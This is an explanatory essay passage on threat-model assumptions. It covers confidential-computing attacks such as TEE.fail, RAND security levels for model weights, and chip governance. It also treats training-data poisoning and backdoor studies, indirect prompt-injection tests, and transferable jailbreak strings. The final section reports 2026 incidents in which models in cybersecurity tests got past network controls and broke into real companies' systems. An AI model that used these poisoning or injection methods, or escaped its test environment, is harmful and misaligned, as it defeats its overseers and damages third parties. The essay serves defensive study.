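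There are engineering reasons for excluding physical attacks from the threat model. Intel told Goodin that fully protecting memory against them would make servers significantly more expensive to own. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. TDX and SEV-SNP still help against a more common threat, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely and has no physical access to the machine. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, and TEE.fail requires control of the kernel as well as physical access to the motherboard. If a company gives kernel control and physical access to different people, one dishonest employee may not be able to carry out the attack alone.

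The objection is that customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. Unlike Rowhammer, these attacks still need physical access, but the operator already has that and controls the kernel too. Schneier (2025) argued in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin much the same.

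Which side is right depends on who the operator is. A bank that rents servers from a major cloud company mostly wants protection from hackers and rogue employees, and it gets much of that protection. In the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues attacked, anyone could join with their own server by presenting a valid attestation. The operator in such a network may be a stranger who is able and willing to tamper with the hardware, so a security guarantee that excludes physical attacks is worth little there. Goodin points out that a government could also order an otherwise trustworthy cloud company to carry out the attack.

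Guarding the building also doesn't stop an attacker from extracting a key from a server at home and using it to sign attestations for a different machine. A dishonest administrator at a well-guarded data centre could therefore deceive customers without touching any hardware there. This is close to what ARM meant by a class break, because one physical attack makes a software attack possible elsewhere. The forged attestations would stop working if Intel learned which key had leaked and revoked it.

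On some AMD servers, attackers can forge attestation without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a chain of two software attacks on EPYC Milan processors. The first runs the attacker's code on the security processor inside the chip, and the second reads out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The paper covers only the Milan generation, but an operator of those servers who had ruled out attestation forgery because nobody could reach the motherboard would have been wrong.

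### Checking where the server is

Developers can change software to avoid repeating encrypted blocks. TEE.fail suggests storing a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that each 16-byte block is always different. This halves the amount of sensitive data that fits in the same memory, and developers would have to rewrite how their programs store secrets.

Most practical responses concern where the server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking that a server belongs to a known cloud, or accepting only particular processors that someone has confirmed are in a safe place. Accepting only listed processors also stops an attacker from using a key stolen from any other machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes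 that organizations vouch for machines, and describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

These checks make attacks much harder, but they require the customer to rely again on the operator's guards, hiring and honesty. The hardware then serves mainly to limit what a remote intruder can do.

### Model weights and the thieves that developers plan for

AI developers face the same question about their own staff and buildings. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out five classes of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), along with five security levels meant to stop them:

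| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
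| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

An amateur could afford the equipment used in TEE.fail. Amateurs used to lack the money and tools to access the memory bus, but now the main barrier is the physical security around the server. RAND recommends confidential computing, among other measures, to protect weights in use. A developer that follows this advice on rented servers still needs to assess the operator's physical security separately.

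In May 2025, shortly before applying stricter security to a new model, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that security had to withstand. The revised policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, covered criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insider risk. Its definition of basic insider risk left out employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. The policy also excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and state programmes that target the company specifically.

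Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had no such list, but recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from level 2 for some kinds of misuse to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Recommending level 2 implicitly excludes organized criminals and insiders. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed kinds of security controls, such as access management and layered defences, which makes its exclusions harder to identify.

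Developers have a reasonable argument for leaving the strongest attackers out of their threat models. RAND judged that security level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that can't promise that level of protection can still state its limits so that others can judge them. Engineers also need access to weights for their work, and restrictions slow them down.

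Excluding insiders is harder to defend than excluding states. An insider can supply what an outsider would find hardest to get, such as a login or ten minutes beside a server. A state can also recruit an insider, so a threat model that treats the two as separate attackers may underestimate both. The exclusion also leaves out the people with the most access, whose mistakes and deliberate thefts can look alike in the logs.

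### Chips that enforce rules on their owners

Some proposals for governing AI would use features on the chips to enforce export controls or limits on training. The possible attacker is then the chip's owner, who has physical access to it for years, so a threat model that excludes physical access would leave out the main threat.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips and compare the records with what the owner had declared. The scheme relies on chips keeping accurate records between visits, and on inspectors being able to find them. Later proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would put the chip and a supervising processor inside an enclosure that disables them if someone breaks in.

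The tamper protection doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because an owner has to defeat it on each of the thousands of chips that a large training run needs. But defeating it has to be expensive for each chip. Suppose it costs $1,000 per chip and the owner has 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. Defeating the protection on all of them would cost $10 million, only about 3% of the $300 million the owner paid for the chips. The protection is much more useful against an owner who wants to appear compliant, because inspectors might notice even a few broken seals.

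Location checks need less from the hardware. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require them for export-controlled AI chips. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 ms means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

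The reply establishes only the location of the key. If an owner can copy the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer near the server can use it to reply while the chip runs in another country. TEE.fail's method would not obtain an NVIDIA GPU's identity key, which Gu and colleagues describe as burned into the chip and readable by only one of its internal processors. But AMD had also kept the secret seed of its Milan processors inside the chip, and researchers extracted it with software.

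## Access assumptions about training data, prompts, weights and test environments

ARM excluded glitching from its threat model because it thought attackers lacked the necessary access, and AI researchers and developers have excluded some attacks that involve no hardware fault for the same reason. They assumed that an attacker had to control a large share of a model's training data, that only the user could give a model instructions, that some attacks required the model's weights, and that a model under test could not reach real systems. Experiments and accidents have since contradicted all four assumptions, though some only in part.

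### Buying a place in the training data

Developers train large models on text and images from the public web, far more than anyone could check by hand. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds material to this data to change what the model learns. In most early experiments, the attacker already controlled some of the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get that control.

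Researchers share many image datasets as only captions and the web addresses of the images, to avoid storage costs and copyright problems. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different image at the listed address.

At 2023 prices, someone could buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M this way for $60 a year. The datasets list roughly 400 million and 700 million images. Even a new dataset could be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

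Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests to find out whether people still downloaded such datasets. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages. Separately, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

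This attack required no special rights. The attacker only had to buy a domain and use the published list of addresses, which showed exactly which images developers would download. Wikipedia was also predictable, because it publishes copies of all its articles twice a month and processes the articles in a known order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before its turn, and the edit would stay in the copy even if a volunteer removed it from the website minutes later.

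Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks in two datasets and found none. They recommended that datasets include a hash of each image so users can detect changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking hashes also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized.

### How many documents it takes

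Earlier poisoning experiments on language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does get harder in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

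Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used. The researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 documents. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

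The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and did every run three times, which made 72 models in all. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

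The study therefore greatly reduced the estimated intensity an attacker needs, at least for a simple backdoor. But producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. In another experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

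In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack. They trained three small models on poisoned text, gave them clean post-training, and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The poison was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer.

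The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. The results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, were:

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of the training data | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary file path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4%, in a single training run |

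The old assumption that an attacker needs a large share of the training data still has some support for harmful actions. The attack worked reliably only with half a million documents, though Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with fewer. Even a 1.4% rate could matter, because an attacker may get many chances if many people use the agent.

Nobody knows how these results would apply to the largest commercial models. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, which suggests that bigger models are more vulnerable. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend when they used poisoned data to make models favour one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about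 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Clean training can also remove a backdoor entirely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a later stage of safety training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Similar safety training hardly affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor, possibly because theirs concerned computer commands, while the first concerned harmful requests, which safety training deals with directly.

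### Which planted text reaches the model

Anthropic argued in its account of the 250-document study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a particular developer's training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could be sure of getting one web page included could make that page longer instead of adding more pages.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites. In a sample of about 180,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced some of these comments with poisoned ones in their stored copies and ran the pages through the standard steps for preparing training data. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. The overall chance is therefore

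0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible if the commenting is automated. Their estimate may be too optimistic, though, because it counts every page with comments as usable, while some sites require a login or delete spam. It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens.

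Graf and colleagues found that the content of automatically placed advertisements doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract from a page. Anyone can pay to show an advertisement on thousands of websites, but doing so wouldn't plant text in data collected this way. A developer who uses such a crawler can reasonably exclude this route, though one whose crawler also captures advertisements would have to test it again.

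An attacker learns the result of poisoning training data later than the result of a hardware fault. Someone running a program that hammers its own memory can check within minutes whether a bit has flipped. Someone who plants text may wait months for a developer to train on it, and the developer can search the data and the finished model for signs of tampering. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. But if the developer misses the poison, every copy of the model has the backdoor, and restarting the computer doesn't remove it.

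### Instructions that don't come from the user

People have long used clever prompts to trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the user, who could do little to anyone else's conversation. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that this assumption no longer held once companies connected chatbots to search engines and email.

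A language model receives the user's request and any documents it retrieves as text, and it has no dependable way to tell instructions from information. If a web page contains an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text hidden from the user on that page could change how the chatbot behaved.

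An attacker only has to publish a page or send an email to reach the model. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's system, because the model acts with whatever rights the user has given it. An agent that can read someone's files and send messages could therefore send those files to the attacker. As with Throwhammer, the attacker runs no code on the victim's machine.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, a public competition. In three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents based on 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that concealed it. The attackers succeeded 8,648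 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would often have to guess both. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, and a real attacker can try more than once.

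Other tests have produced higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) reported an average attack success rate of 19.6%, as judged by a language model. Newer or larger models were not always safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. These figures are not directly comparable with the competition's, because the competition counted participants' unsuccessful drafts and usually required the agent to hide what it had done.

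Developers now include outsiders in their threat models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and inserted attacks only where an arbitrary outsider could plausibly have written text. A program trained on successful human attacks generated the inserted attacks.

The comparison with Rowhammer fails because prompt injection doesn't make anything malfunction. Rowhammer breaks the rule that memory changes only when something writes to it. No such rule keeps a language model from acting on text in a document, and users often want it to, for example when they ask an agent to follow a manual. The most dependable defences therefore limit what the agent may do. Hu and colleagues also recommend such limits against poisoned agents, including minimal access rights and human confirmation before risky actions. Developers can also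 retrain a model and replace every copy they run, which memory makers can't do with chips they have already sold.

### Attacks built on someone else's weights

A person who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the probability of a particular answer. A program can use these values, called gradients, to adjust a prompt step by step until the model gives an answer it should withhold. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret, so outsiders can't calculate gradients for them. That seemed to rule out such attacks on closed models.

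An attacker without access to a model's weights can develop the attack on a different model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues optimized short strings of text using gradients calculated from models with public weights. Some of the same strings also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, when entered through the public chat window.

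Attackers can develop an attack on an open model before using it on a closed one, much as they can prepare a voltage attack on their own phone before using it on someone else's. But two phones of the same type share a design that the attacker knows. Different companies may have built the open and closed models in different ways, so it is harder to predict whether an attack will transfer. The company that runs the closed model can also see every prompt and block an account that keeps sending suspicious ones.

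Recent evidence is mixed on whether prompt injection attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues found prompt injection strategies that worked on models from several companies and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. They also published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but did not transfer to any closed model.

Those 95 failures are weak evidence that closed models are secure. The researchers published only some of the attacks on open models, and they may have chosen those because they were harmless to closed ones. They shared the remaining attack texts privately with developers and government institutes. Participants also wrote their attacks through a web page, so the result provides little evidence about gradient-based attacks.

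The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives another reason to expect imperfect transfer. It warns against comparing models on its results, partly because Gray Swan had trained its attacking program against Claude models, and the attacks may work better on some models than others.

Keeping a model's weights secret still makes some attacks harder, including those that require choosing which bits to flip in memory. It offers much less protection against misleading prompts, since the competition's participants broke closed models without access to their weights.

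### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test how well a model can hack by letting it attack computers set up for the purpose. The test environment is supposed to be separate from real systems, so the tests should not put anyone else at risk. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that this separation had failed.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, explains that models in an internal security test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

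The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, another company's test environment and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs.

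That is about one run in 23,500, but a company that runs tests on this scale can expect even rare failures. The review also took place after the break-ins, so it could not have stopped them.

The barrier failed in different ways at Anthropic and OpenAI. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* that someone had inadvertently left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. The models therefore had internet access from the start, although the people running the tests believed they didn't. OpenAI had controls in place, but its models got around them by exploiting security flaws in shared systems. Checking the network settings might have prevented the first kind of failure, but to prevent the second, the test's designers would have had to treat the model as an intruder who would look for flaws in the test environment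 itself.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI monitored customers' use of its released models more closely than its own tests of a less restricted model.

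These incidents have less in common with hardware faults than the other cases do. No outsider planned them, the computers did what their software told them to, and the model supplied the skill that a human attacker would otherwise have needed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Alignment failures have no equivalent in memory chips, which don't search for ways to cause a fault.

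OpenAI is restricting network access across its research systems, testing its own barriers regularly and monitoring the reasoning that models write down as they work. It also plans to change how it trains models and checks their behaviour. The monitoring is especially useful because it can alert staff to a model that is trying to get out, even if the model is using a flaw in the barriers that nobody has found yet.
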